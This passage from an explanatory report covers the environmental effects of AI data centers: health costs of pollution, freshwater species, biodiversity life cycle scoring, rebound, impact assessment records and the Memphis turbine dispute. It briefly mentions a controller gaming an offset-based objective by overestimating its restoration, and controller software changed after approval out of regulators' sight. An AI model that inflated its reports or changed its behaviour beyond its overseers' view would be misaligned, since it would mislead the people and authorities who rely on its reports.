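An increase of 0.01 micrograms is too small for a monitor to distinguish from normal variation, and a hospital could not identify the additional death. The result relies on the assumption that risk rises in proportion to pollution even for tiny increases. Evidence from large populations broadly supports this assumption, but nobody can check it for a single data center.

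*The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 paper by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and others, made this kind of estimate for AI, from chip manufacturing to the operation of data centers. It used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency that converts changes in emissions into health effects and costs for each county. The paper's first version estimated that the health burden of US data centers could exceed $20 billion a year in 2030. This projection depends on how much electricity data centers will use and which power stations will supply it. Ren also co-wrote both water papers above, so the three papers do not come from independent groups.

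### Freshwater species

Henriette Jager and Hyun Seok Yoon reviewed the risks to fish, mussels and other freshwater life in the United States. According to NC Sea Grant's *Are Data Centers a Threat to Freshwater Fisheries?*, they compared existing data on water scarcity linked to data centers with data on where freshwater species are most diverse. Water scarcity and high species diversity overlap in parts of the eastern United States, which have many fish and mussel species and large human populations.

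An overlap map shows where damage could occur. A data center harms mussels in a particular stream only if its water or electricity supply changes that stream when the mussels are vulnerable, and by enough to hurt them. The map doesn't show whether any of these conditions is met, or whether a species has already declined for other reasons, such as farming or older dams.

Several of the risks Jager and Yoon discuss come from electricity generation. Power stations that burn fuel draw cooling water and can return it warmer, and data centers that run all night could prolong that heating. Warm water can interfere with spawning migrations and larval development. Jager and Yoon also looked at proposals to add turbines to dams that now generate no power, because hydropower can block migrating fish.

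Server cooling can also warm fresh water, but this is probably a smaller problem at most sites. Han and colleagues report that data centers most commonly send their wastewater to municipal treatment plants, where it mixes with sewage before reaching a river. The risk would be greater at a site that discharged directly into a small stream.

Jager and Yoon's suggestions include using recycled water, screening water intakes to keep fish out, and building where water is less scarce. A cooling controller could do little about any of these, but it could affect how much water and electricity the data center uses during a spawning season if someone gave it the dates.

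The review does not include before-and-after counts of fish or mussels at an operating data center. Such a study would again use a before-after-control-impact design. Suppose biologists count 200 mussels in a stretch of stream before a data center opens and 150 two years later. If counts in similar streams nearby fell from 210 to 160, the data center probably had little effect, but if they stayed at 210, it may have caused the decline. Because animal numbers vary widely from year to year, biologists would need several control streams and several years of counts from before the opening.

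Biologists would have to start such a study before construction, possibly before the developer announced the project. Without earlier counts, they could only compare current conditions upstream and downstream, which may have differed even before the data center was built.

### Noise and light

Residents near data centers often describe a continuous hum or drone. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid found that evidence of its effects comes mostly from measurements at individual sites, not from systematic studies of how much noise people hear and for how long. Research on other noise sources links long-term noise to poor sleep and heart disease, so similar effects near a loud data center are plausible.

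The evidence for animals is also indirect. Ecological studies have found that noise from human activity can change animals' behavior, physiology and reproduction, but Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that these findings are not specific to data centers. A constant hum might drown out the calls of frogs or birds, and animals might get used to it or move away. Counting animals at several distances from the fans, and at similar quiet sites, would help show whether they stay or leave.

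The evidence on artificial light has similar gaps. Bright lights at night can disorient migrating birds and attract insects, but this evidence comes from places such as cities, towers and roads. A floodlit data center probably affects insects much as a floodlit warehouse does, but no study described here has counted insects at either.

### How much of this could a controller change?

A controller that cut a data center's electricity use by 3% would also cut the heat the center releases by 3%. The 0.8 °C of downwind warming measured in Phoenix would then fall by about 0.02 °C, which is far too little to detect from a moving car.

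Changing the cooling method could have a much larger effect. At a plant with both evaporative and dry cooling, a controller that switched to dry cooling on a hot afternoon would save water but send more hot air toward the neighbors. Fan speed also has immediate effects outside. By a common engineering rule, slowing a fan by 20% makes it about 5 decibels quieter, though the chillers may then have to work harder.

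None of the studies in this section tested choices like these. Even a perfect before-after-control-impact study of a new AI-run data center would measure only the effect of the facility as a whole. To isolate the controller's effect, researchers would need to change the control software at a data center that was already running.

The old and new controllers could run on alternate days, as in the Trane trials, while thermometers and microphones outside measure heat and noise. Warm air and sound disperse within minutes, so one controller's effects would not carry over into the next day's readings.

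Peak water use would take longer to study because it depends on the few hottest days of the year. If a summer has ten such days and the controllers alternate, each would run on about five of them. A single extreme day could then determine the result, so researchers would probably need several summers of data.

An operator with many sites could instead switch some of them to AI control and use the rest as a comparison group. Suppose peak-day withdrawals rose from 4.0 to 4.6 million liters at sites that switched, and from 4.0 to 4.4 million at similar sites that kept their old controllers through the same hot summer. The AI would then account for about 200,000 liters of the increase. Utilities' billing meters could provide the withdrawal data if someone read them daily, but researchers would also need the operator to disclose when each site switched.

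## Life cycle accounting, from electricity to species loss

Some of a data center's environmental harm comes from distant power stations and chip factories, where the thermometers and water meters around the data center cannot detect it. Researchers estimate that harm with life cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental burdens of a product or service from manufacture to disposal. A few recent papers extend the calculation to species loss, which could in principle give a controller a single number to minimize.

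### From a unit of service to a species-year

A life cycle assessment starts with a functional unit, which is the amount of service being assessed. For a language model, this might be one answered request. Researchers also set a boundary, which determines whether the assessment includes the effects of mining raw materials or disposing of old servers.

The researchers then compile an inventory of everything the service takes from its surroundings or releases into them, such as liters of water and grams of sulfur dioxide. They group these flows into intermediate categories, called midpoints, each measured in a single unit. Acidification, for example, covers sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia, because all three make soil more acidic. The researchers convert each gas into the amount of sulfur dioxide that would have the same effect.

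The last step multiplies each midpoint by an estimate of the ecosystem damage it causes, in species-years. One species-year could mean that one species is missing from an area for a year, or ten for about five weeks. The estimates are statistical averages of local losses, so a total of one species-year does not mean that any species has gone extinct. The studies below take these estimates from ReCiPe 2016, a widely used method published by the Dutch public health institute.

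### BIRDS

Shi and Ding (2026), in *BIRDS*, apply this method to language models. Their functional unit is one completed request, answered within set limits on how long the user waits. The damage per request is

(P/λ) · Σ I_c(r) · Φ_c(T) + H/(L · λ)

P is the average power draw and λ is the number of requests completed per second, so P/λ is the energy per request. I_c(r) is the amount of midpoint c caused by one kilowatt-hour of electricity in region r, and Φ_c(T) is the damage per unit of that midpoint, added up over T years. H is the damage from making, shipping and discarding the hardware, and L is the hardware's lifetime.

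For example, a server that draws 6 kilowatts and completes 12 requests a second uses 500 joules per request, or 0.00014 kilowatt-hours. In California, that electricity does about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ species-years of damage.

Shi and Ding ran open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters on three kinds of Nvidia GPU, measured the GPUs' power 40 times a second and multiplied the result by PUE. Using the hardware caused more than 95% of the damage on average, and disposal caused almost none. With the average US electricity mix, climate change accounted for 71% of the damage over 20 years and 89% over 100 years. Most of the rest of the 20-year total came from acidification and ground-level ozone.

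They then multiplied the damage per token by the token volumes that companies report. Google's volume reached 103 trillion a day in May 2026. At 100 trillion a day, the damage comes to about 0.85 species-years annually.

The 0.85 species-years are a small part of the damage from data centers. If 89% of that loss comes from climate change, the climate share corresponds to about 270,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.15% of the 175 million tonnes that the IEA's projections imply for all data centers. At the same damage per tonne, the full 175 million tonnes come to about 490 species-years. The 0.85 covers only one large company's volume of tokens, and it is probably too low even for that, because Shi and Ding measured only the GPUs' power, ran them at their most efficient load and may have used smaller models than Google does.

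Shi and Ding also divide the damage per request by a quality score between 0 and 1, because low damage per request is less of an advantage if users have to ask again. By this measure, the smallest models did badly, and the best conventional ones had about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Lightly loaded servers also did badly, since they spread their idle power over few requests. A scheduler could reduce this waste by concentrating work on fewer machines.

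### One gigawatt-hour in California, France and Norway

*BIRDS* gives the midpoints for a kilowatt-hour in several regions. For one gigawatt-hour in California, with damage added up over 100 years, the calculation is:

| Midpoint | Amount | Species-years per unit | Damage (ten-thousandths of a species-year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 198,000 kg of carbon dioxide | 2.80 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.54 |
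| Water consumption | 5,580 m³ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.75 |
| Acidification | 65 kg of sulfur dioxide | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14 |
| Ozone formation | 157 kg of nitrogen oxides | 1.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 6.63 |

The same gigawatt-hour does 0.000252 species-years of damage in France, 62% less than in California. That is equivalent to one species being missing for about two hours, compared with almost six hours in California.

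France has the lowest total damage of the four regions in the paper, but Norway has the lowest carbon emissions and the United Kingdom the lowest water consumption. Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, and its reservoirs lose water to evaporation. The paper puts this loss at 23,800 cubic meters per gigawatt-hour, which does 0.00032 species-years of damage, more than France's total.

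This ranking is fragile. It uses the same factor for water everywhere, so a liter that evaporates in rainy Norway counts as much as one in dry California. The amount of water hydropower uses is also uncertain. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figure is 6.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of the Norwegian one. It would lower Norway's water damage to 0.9 ten-thousandths, which might be enough to put Norway ahead of France.

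Annual averages also hide hourly changes. Shi and Ding checked hourly data for many combinations of sample days in 2024. The best region for carbon differed from the best region for biodiversity in 18% of hours in the median combination, and in more than 60% of hours in some combinations.

### How far ahead to count the damage

The choice of time horizon has an even larger effect, as the factors in *BIRDS* make clear:

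| Time horizon | Damage of 1 GWh in California (ten-thousandths of a species-year) | Carbon dioxide that does as much damage as 1 m³ of water | Best of the four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.4 | 0.001 kg | Norway |
| 100 years | 6.6 | 4.8 kg | France |
| 1,000 years | 50.6 | 0.54 kg | Norway |

Norway scores better over 1,000 years because carbon dioxide does most of its damage after the first century, and over 20 years because water use adds very little to the score. ReCiPe's 20-year factor for water use includes harm to freshwater species but not to land plants, which account for almost all of the 100-year factor. The freshwater part is so small that harm to fish and mussels barely affects even the 100-year score.

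The choice of horizon depends partly on how much weight people give to the distant future, so no experiment could settle which one is right. An operator could truthfully call either France or Norway better for wildlife by choosing the horizon. Shi and Ding advise treating their results as comparative estimates, not exact measurements of damage, but the comparisons can also change with the horizon.

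### What the boundary leaves out

The group's earlier model covered whole computing systems. In *When Servers Meet Species*, Shi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) estimated that the electricity for Perlmutter, a US supercomputer that uses 27.4 gigawatt-hours a year, does 0.0025 species-years of damage annually, about 60 times the yearly share of its hardware's damage.

The earlier model counted only acidification, toxicity and nutrient pollution, which causes algal blooms. It left out climate change and water consumption, so its damage per kilowatt-hour is a seventh of what *BIRDS* gives for California's fairly clean grid. It also rated hydropower very favorably. Under that model, moving Perlmutter to Québec, where dams generate nearly all the electricity, cut the damage from its electricity by 94%. *BIRDS*, however, ranks hydropower-rich Norway behind France, mainly because it counts water consumption.

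Neither model includes the land that dams flood or the fish migrations they block. *BIRDS* has no category for land use, so a data center built on a wetland gets the same score as one built on a parking lot. Noise, light and local heat are missing too.

The models also leave out most of the damage from mining, which makes hardware look less harmful than it is. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) cites a life cycle study in which one year of a generative AI service required as much metal and mineral as 5,659 smartphones. Almost all of it was for users' devices and web servers, which *BIRDS* does not cover.

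In tests on a research computing cluster, *Job-level Carbon and Water Footprint Estimation for HPC* (2026) found that running the machines produced most of the carbon emissions, but making them used most of the water. This is consistent with the 95% figure in *BIRDS*, because water accounts for only a few percent of the damage with the average US electricity mix.

A controller could affect the hardware's share by running servers hotter, which saves cooling energy but may wear them out sooner. Suppose hardware causes 5% of the damage, electricity causes the rest, and a controller shortens the hardware's life from five years to four. The yearly damage from hardware rises by a quarter, which adds 1.25% to the total. If the controller also cuts electricity use by 5%, that subtracts 4.75%, for a net drop of 3.5%. The trade is worthwhile by this score, though it might not be if the score included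 mining.

### Average and marginal electricity

*BIRDS* uses the average mix of power stations in each region. That is reasonable for attributional life cycle assessment, which divides up responsibility for the damage a grid already does. Because a controller's effect is a change, it should be measured with a consequential assessment, which identifies the power stations that would produce more or less as a result.

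Suppose a scheduler moves one gigawatt-hour of computing from California to France. Calculated with the average factors, the move prevents 0.00041 species-years of damage. But if gas-fired stations emitting 0.40 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour adjust their output in both places, climate damage falls by 0.00112 species-years in California and rises by the same amount in France, so the move achieves almost nothing.

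Average factors can also understate a benefit. If a cooling controller in France saves a gigawatt-hour and a gas-fired power plant generates less as a result, the saving prevents at least 11.2 ten-thousandths of damage, more than four times the 2.5 calculated with the average factor.

These examples assume that the electricity comes from gas-fired power stations, which may not hold. A large permanent load, for instance, may lead a utility to build a new power station. Ullah and colleagues cite research in which flexible computing lowered the cost of running a grid but increased its emissions, because the grid had little renewable energy. A scheduler designed to use low-priced electricity could have the same effect by moving work to hours when coal stations have spare capacity.

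### Species-years as a controller's objective

Shi, Shen and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Energy*, have tested biodiversity as an objective in simulation. They give the damage per kilowatt-hour of computing as

PUE · B + WUE · S · F

B is the damage per kilowatt-hour of grid electricity, S is a factor for local water stress, and F is the damage per unit of water consumed on site.

For some decisions, this score is no more useful than a measurement of energy use. At a given place and time, PUE, WUE and the other factors are the same for every model and GPU, so the option that uses the least energy also does the least operational damage to the climate, water and biodiversity. Even when the researchers included the damage from making the hardware, the four measures gave different best options in only 4 of 882 cases.

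The best region depends on which impact is measured. Among six cities, Melbourne was best for energy, Los Angeles for carbon, Kuala Lumpur for water and Frankfurt for biodiversity. Choosing Melbourne would do nearly three times as much damage to biodiversity as choosing Frankfurt. Los Angeles, Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt each used at most 8.4% more energy than Melbourne, so a scheduler that minimized only energy use would give up large environmental gains for a small energy saving.

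Their own scheduler balances the four measures. For each one, it calculates the percentage by which a plan exceeds the lowest achievable value, and it minimizes the largest of these excesses. In a simulated day of requests spread over twelve regions, the largest excess was typically 75%, compared with 158% for an existing method that considers carbon and water and 568% for minimizing energy alone.

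This avoids setting weights by hand, but it treats a 75% excess in energy as equally bad as a 75% excess in biodiversity damage. It also counts some harm more than once, because carbon and water are measured separately and also contribute to the biodiversity score.

A cooling controller changes PUE and WUE, so it could use the score to weigh electricity against water. Each hour, the 10-megawatt plant in the drought example either evaporates 18 cubic meters of water or uses an extra 1.5 megawatt-hours for dry cooling. With gas-fired electricity and the 100-year factors from *BIRDS*, evaporation causes 0.24 millionths of a species-year of damage and dry cooling causes 1.7 millionths. A controller that minimized this score would evaporate water throughout the drought, as the cost minimizer did.

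Local water stress can reverse the result. Dry cooling does less damage if S is above 7, and the scarcity factors that Talukder and colleagues use for US counties go up to 100. But Shi and colleagues (2026) give each region a single value of S, which doesn't rise in dry months. A controller would need at least monthly values, and preferably ones based on current river flow.

Even then, the damage would rise in proportion to the water used. When ten plants share a stream, this has an advantage over impact penalties that compare the stream with and without a single plant, because each plant is responsible for its own 5 liters a second and cannot calculate its effect as zero. However, the score weights every liter equally, including the one that takes the stream below the level its fish need. It is therefore better suited to comparing regions than to protecting a particular stream.

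### Rebound

All these calculations hold the amount of computing fixed, so they leave out rebound, the extra use that follows when computing becomes cheaper. Ullah and colleagues, who found no control study that subtracted it, propose this formula:

Net saving = [E(π₀, μ₀) − E(π, μ₀)] − [E(π, μ_ε) − E(π, μ₀)]

E is the energy used, π₀ the old controller, π the new one and μ₀ the original demand for computing. The first bracket is the energy saved at that demand, which is what studies report. The second is the energy used by the extra computing. The new demand is μ_ε = μ₀(1 + εδ), where δ is the fraction by which the unit cost of computing falls. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which demand grows for each 1% fall in cost.

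Suppose a plant uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and a new controller saves 5% of it. If the unit cost of computing also falls by 5%, and energy use is proportional to computing, the results are:

| Elasticity | Growth in computing | Energy for the extra computing | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3% | 2.85 GWh | 2.15 GWh |
| 1.0 | 5% | 4.75 GWh | 0.25 GWh |
| 1.2 | 6% | 5.70 GWh | −0.70 GWh |

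The saving disappears at an elasticity of about 1.05. Above that, the more efficient controller increases energy use, an outcome known as the Jevons paradox.

A 5% fall in the unit cost is an extreme assumption, because customers also pay for chips, buildings and staff. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost, saving 5% of the electricity lowers the unit cost by 0.5%. At an elasticity of 1.2, computing then grows by 0.6%, and the plant's net saving is 4.4 gigawatt-hours instead of 5.

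Rebound is worse for a resource whose use the controller already increases. If a controller saves electricity by evaporating more water, any extra computing increases water use further, regardless of the elasticity of demand.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Ullah and colleagues found no data to estimate the elasticity from and recommend reporting results for a range of values. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how demand for language models responds to price, using records from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace for such models. Their preliminary short-run estimates are just above one, which they interpret as leaving limited scope for the Jevons paradox.

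An elasticity just above one is close to the break-even point in the example, so cheaper computing would probably not increase total energy use by much. But if customers received the full saving as lower prices, rebound could cancel nearly all of the energy saved.

These estimates may not apply directly to a data center. When one model becomes cheaper, some of its new users come from rival models, so total computing grows by less than that model's own use. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some new models mainly attracted new users while others mainly took demand from competitors. The response could also be larger over several years than the short-run figure, as companies build products that were previously too expensive to run.

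## Environmental impact assessment and its record

A life cycle score can rank regions, but it can't show whether a particular stream has enough water for another data center. Environmental impact assessment is the legal procedure for examining such questions before an authority approves a project. It began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, and many countries now use it, according to *Lessons from an International Initiative to Set and Share Good Practice*, an article on health in such assessments.

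### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to build the imaginary riverside data center, which would evaporate 1.5 million liters a day. The authority first screens the project, deciding whether it is large or risky enough to need a full assessment. If it is, scoping determines which effects to study, over what area and for how many years. A study area that ends two kilometers downstream would exclude a wetland five kilometers downstream.

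Specialists then survey baseline conditions, such as the river's flow, the noise at night and the species present. They also compare alternatives, such as another site or dry cooling. One alternative is normally "no action", a forecast of what would happen if nobody built the data center. This forecast can differ from the baseline, because the river might fall anyway if farms upstream pumped more water each year.

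The next step is to predict the impact. Evaporating 1.5 million liters a day takes about 17 liters a second, so a river that carries 200 liters a second in late summer would lose nearly 9% of its flow. Someone then has to judge whether that loss is significant.

If an expected effect is significant, the developer proposes mitigation, in a conventional order of preference. The developer could avoid the effect by building elsewhere, reduce it by using dry cooling in August, restore the riverbank after construction, or offset the remaining damage by improving a wetland at another site. The authority then rejects the project or approves it, usually with conditions such as a maximum daily water withdrawal.

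Many approvals also require monitoring during operation. If the predictions missed or underestimated an effect, the operator may have to change the mitigation, as *Considering Fish as Recipients of Ecosystem Services Provides a Framework* explains. Practitioners call this adaptive management. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from the professional body for Australia and New Zealand, warns that it depends on well-targeted monitoring and effective responses. The riverside operator, for example, would not know to cut back in August if it measured only its yearly water total.

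The people who predict a project's environmental harm often work for the company that wants to build it. In the European Union, the developer prepares the assessment report. In the United States, a federal agency is responsible for the report, but since 2023 the agency has been able to let the developer write it.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

In Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), Paul Culhane describes an early audit of US impact statements. His team read 29 statements from the 1970s, for projects such as dams, highways and power plants, and found 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained a number, and only one gave a numerical probability.

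The team then compared 239 forecasts with what had happened. Sixty-nine, or 29%, were about right, and only 15 were plainly wrong. But 64 were so vague that almost any outcome would have fit. For example, officials predicted that the school system in St. Paul, Minnesota, could handle the children from a new housing development. Enrollment at the local school could have fallen or doubled without proving the forecast wrong. Counting the vague forecasts as correct would raise the success rate from 29% to 56%.

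More definite forecasts could be badly wrong. Federal housing officials wrote that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range" beside a Virginia housing development. In April 1983, stray bullets hit several of the development's houses and yards.

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions for 28 British projects:

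| Result | Predictions | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

Of the predictions that could be checked, 79% were accurate or nearly so. The accuracy of the others is unknown, mostly because data were lacking, the predictions were too vague, or the effects depended on time.

In Australia, Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit covered only predictions that were quantified, testable and critical to the project. Their accuracy averaged 44%. This figure measures how close the predicted size of an effect came to the actual size, so it isn't comparable with the British figure of 79%. Predictions were less accurate where the effect proved worse than predicted, averaging 33%, compared with 53% elsewhere.

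Assessors seldom seem to miss an effect altogether. Wood and colleagues found six unpredicted impacts and Culhane found three. However, Culhane's team relied on interviews and existing records, and could obtain only nine sets of biological measurements. The team therefore had little chance of discovering changes that nobody had measured, such as the disappearance of frogs near a dam.

One audit had more data, including ten years of wildlife records. *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (Read 1994) checked the impact statement for Olympic Dam, an Australian mine. The statement had listed or predicted over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species that biologists later recorded there, though it did less well on mammals. The initial field survey was of little value, but the review of existing literature was essential. However, identifying which species live at a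 site is much easier than predicting how many will survive the project.

### Significance and mitigation

A more recent review suggests that judgments about significance and mitigation are weaker than the predictions. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) covers 68 statements from seven countries, most of them begun between 2012 and 2015. The median statement listed two significant impacts from the project itself and no significant cumulative ones, meaning impacts in combination with other projects.

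In every statement, assessors relied mainly on professional judgment to decide which impacts were significant, and 69% of the statements did not clearly describe the criteria. In the statements that rated significance both before and after mitigation, assessors identified 447 significant impacts with planned mitigation and concluded that mitigation would make 425 of them (95%) insignificant. None of the 68 statements documented both how effective the mitigation would be and how uncertain that estimate was. Some promises were also empty because the developer agreed to act only "where feasible" or "to the extent possible".

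Assessments can also miss harm if they cover too short a period. For eight of nine mines that risked releasing acidic water, the impact statements covered only a short time after closure, usually no more than four years, although such pollution can last for decades or centuries.

By the time of the review, authorities had approved 78% of the projects and rejected 4%, with the rest undecided. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may discourage harmful projects before anyone writes a statement, or lead developers to improve them, so these figures don't prove that it is a formality. Still, a method that reclassifies 95% of significant impacts as insignificant without estimating the uncertainty deserves little confidence.

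Mohd Radzuan and Martin (2024), in *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, found a similar pattern in 20 Indian reports, which were again weakest on significance and mitigation. They graded the reports against a checklist and did not measure the air afterward, so their result concerns the quality of the documents.

### Data centers in the United States

Judge writes that planning regimes all require environmental impact analysis, often with airflow simulations of the pollutants, noise and heat around a data center. This overstates the requirements in the United States if it means a full impact assessment. NEPA applies only to major federal actions, such as funding a project, leasing federal land or issuing certain permits. A company that builds on private land with its own money may need no federal review. California and some other states have their own assessment laws,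 but elsewhere the main check may be local zoning.

When NEPA applies, the agency chooses among three levels of review. It can use a categorical exclusion, which exempts a type of action that normally has no significant effect. Otherwise, it can write a short environmental assessment or a full environmental impact statement. Since 2023 the law has generally limited assessments to 75 pages and one year, and impact statements to 150 pages and two years, not counting appendices.

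In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what a review has to cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the effects of drilling more oil at one end or refining it at the other, because these were separate projects. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far a review should extend. An agency that issues a wetland permit for a data center could probably now leave a separate power station that a utility builds to supply the center out of its review, even if most of the air pollution would come from the power station.

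In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for related equipment such as power lines. He told agencies to identify categorical exclusions that could cover these projects. The order also presumes that federal financial aid does not trigger NEPA review if it covers less than half of a project's cost, so $400 million in federal loans for a $1 billion campus would not normally trigger one. The order cannot change NEPA, but it changes how agencies apply it. According to the World Resources Institute, federal policies of this kind have shortened environmental reviews and reduced opportunities for local people to comment.

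Residents may also lack the information they need to comment. The institute cites a review of 31 Virginia municipalities with existing or proposed data centers, 25 of which had signed non-disclosure agreements with developers. Local governments can negotiate commitments from developers. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, for example, approved an agreement that commits a developer to clean energy, noise reduction, and payments for the local economy and climate goals.

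### Data centers in the European Union

The EU's 2011 assessment directive, amended in 2014, has two lists of projects. Projects on the first always need an assessment, and national authorities decide whether those on the second need one. Neither list mentions data centers, so authorities usually have to treat them as industrial estates or urban development, which are on the second list. Two countries can therefore reach different decisions about similar buildings. On-site power can make an assessment mandatory, because combustion plants with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts are on the first list.

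EU rules from 2023 and 2024 also require reporting on data centers that are already running. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report every year on each site's energy use, water use, reused waste heat and renewable energy. The public sees only combined figures for groups of sites.

These reports could show that a site used more water this year than last, at least to the officials who can see its data. If a new controller moved five million liters of water use from April to August, the reports would not reveal it, because the yearly total would be the same.

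### The turbines near Memphis

Data center operators sometimes run power equipment before regulators approve it. xAI began running gas turbines at its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and the county issued a permit for 15 of them only in July 2025. A power plant that supplies Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, is also in dispute.

*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the Southaven turbines would need no air permit. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP, a civil rights organization, xAI installed turbines there between August and December, and by April 2026 there were at least 27, with a total capacity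 of at least 495 megawatts.

The NAACP sued that month under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to enforce it. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, calls such suits an "essential backstop" when regulators fail to act. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the case on constitutional grounds. On October 30, she also rejected xAI's request. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's view does not bind the court. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reports that she also found that the NAACP has the legal right to sue.

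These rulings let the case continue but do not establish that xAI broke the law. That question was still open in October, as Jones (2026) noted in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*.

The size of the alleged pollution is unclear. Stan reports that the NAACP estimates potential emissions at about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged figure at over 5,000. 495 megawatts of turbines running all year would emit about 1,600 US tons, by the emission factor that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid use for gas plants without pollution controls. The higher figure would require more turbines or dirtier ones.

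Company managers chose to install the turbines, and state officials decided that the turbines needed no permit. None of these accounts suggests that AI had any part in the dispute. The case matters here because the equipment, which was on trailers, took only months to install, and more than a year after the regulator's decision the courts were still working out which rules applied. An operator can change control software much faster than it can install turbines, and neighbors cannot see the change.

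### Impact assessments and impact penalties

The designer of an impact penalty faces many of the same choices as an environmental assessor.

The "no action" alternative in an environmental impact assessment closely resembles the inaction baseline used to measure an AI agent's side effects, since each describes how the world would have developed without the project or the agent. However, assessors can lose track of old harm if they set a new baseline for each application. If the riverside data center applied to expand after ten years, a new survey would record the river as it is after losing 1.5 million liters a day, and the assessment might count only the additional withdrawal. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same weakness because it resets at every step.

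Significance serves roughly the same purpose as λ, the weight on a penalty, but it works as a threshold. If assessors treat any loss of less than 10% of a stream's flow as insignificant, a plant that takes 9% faces no objection and one that takes 11% may have to redesign its cooling. A penalty on liters weights every liter equally. Neither approach matches a typical stream, where the first liters taken do little harm and later ones do much more. But λ is an explicit number that other people can test in a simulation, whereas most of the statements that Singh and colleagues read did not clearly describe how the assessors had judged significance.

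In impact assessment, an offset is a last resort that makes up for harm, such as restoring one wetland after draining another, but designers of side-effect penalties often treat offsetting as a fault, as when a controller reopens the leaking valve it was rewarded for closing. In either field, a rule that lets good effects compensate for bad ones can overvalue the good ones. If a developer drains two hectares of wetland and restores four elsewhere, the restoration makes up for the loss only if at least half of it works and a hectare in one place is as valuable as a hectare in the other. A controller whose objective allowed such trades would have an incentive to overestimate its restoration.

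Most assessments, like most penalties, fail to deal with cumulative effects. In the example of ten plants on one stream, each takes 5% of the flow, so each would pass a 10% threshold although together they kill the fish. Assessors are at least supposed to consider the other nine, but only 4% of the statements in the review by Singh and colleagues explicitly considered whether impacts might amplify or weaken one another, and none proposed additional mitigation for cumulative impacts. A developer has little power over other people's plants, so a water authority would have to set any limit for the whole stream.

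The greatest difference is who decides. The designers of a controller can choose its baseline and λ without telling anyone outside the company, whereas an assessment produces a public document, a decision by an authority and usually a chance to object in court. Not everyone gets an equal hearing, though, as developers had consulted business groups in 88% of the statements and community organizations in 51%. Assessment is also slow. An authority may decide once in the life of a data center, while the controller chooses new settings every few minutes.

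### When the controller changes after approval

Suppose the authority approved the riverside data center on the prediction that it would evaporate 1.5 million liters a day, and set a legal limit of 2.5 million to leave room for hot weather and growth. Five years later, the operator installs the AI controller that raises evaporation to 1.6 million. The operator has built nothing and stayed within the limit, so it may not have to tell the authority.

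*Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, distinguishes compliance audits from prediction audits. A compliance audit checks whether the operator met the conditions of approval, and this data center would pass. A prediction audit compares the forecast with what happened, and would find evaporation about 7% higher than predicted.

The law rarely requires a new assessment in such a case. In the European Union, a change to an approved project can require one, but the Court of Justice held in 2011 that renewing an airport's operating permit was not a "project" when it involved no physical work on the site. A software update would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2004 that an agency has to supplement an impact statement only while a major federal action remains to be taken. Once a data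 center has its permit, there may be no such action left.

An authority could still write reassessment triggers into the permit, or a town could negotiate them in an agreement like Lancaster's. One trigger could require the operator to report back whenever measured water use exceeds the forecast by 5%. The forecast would have to account for the weather and the computing load, with perhaps one figure for a 25 °C day and another for a 35 °C day. Otherwise, every heatwave would set off the trigger.

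Measured impacts should be compared with the original forecast. If water use grew by 4% a year, a trigger based on the previous year's use would never activate, but one based on the original forecast would activate in the second year, when use was 8% above it.

Another trigger would be a change to the software, before any harm occurred. Some controllers, including the one in the Trane trials, retrain every day, so the trigger could not cover every update. It could be limited to changes in the controller's objective and new control over equipment such as the sprays or the on-site turbines. The operator could then run the new controller in shadow mode through a hot month and show the authority how its choices would have differed. Reviewing that record might take only weeks, because the review would be limited to effects that the controller can change.

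Bond et al. (2024), writing about impact assessment in general, argue that a far more streamlined process could protect the environment better if it drew on more accurate and complete data, which could also support AI tools. A data center already records much of what a short reassessment would need, but its records cover only its own site, so someone would still have to measure effects on the river.

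### Does "Earth alignment" provide a limit?

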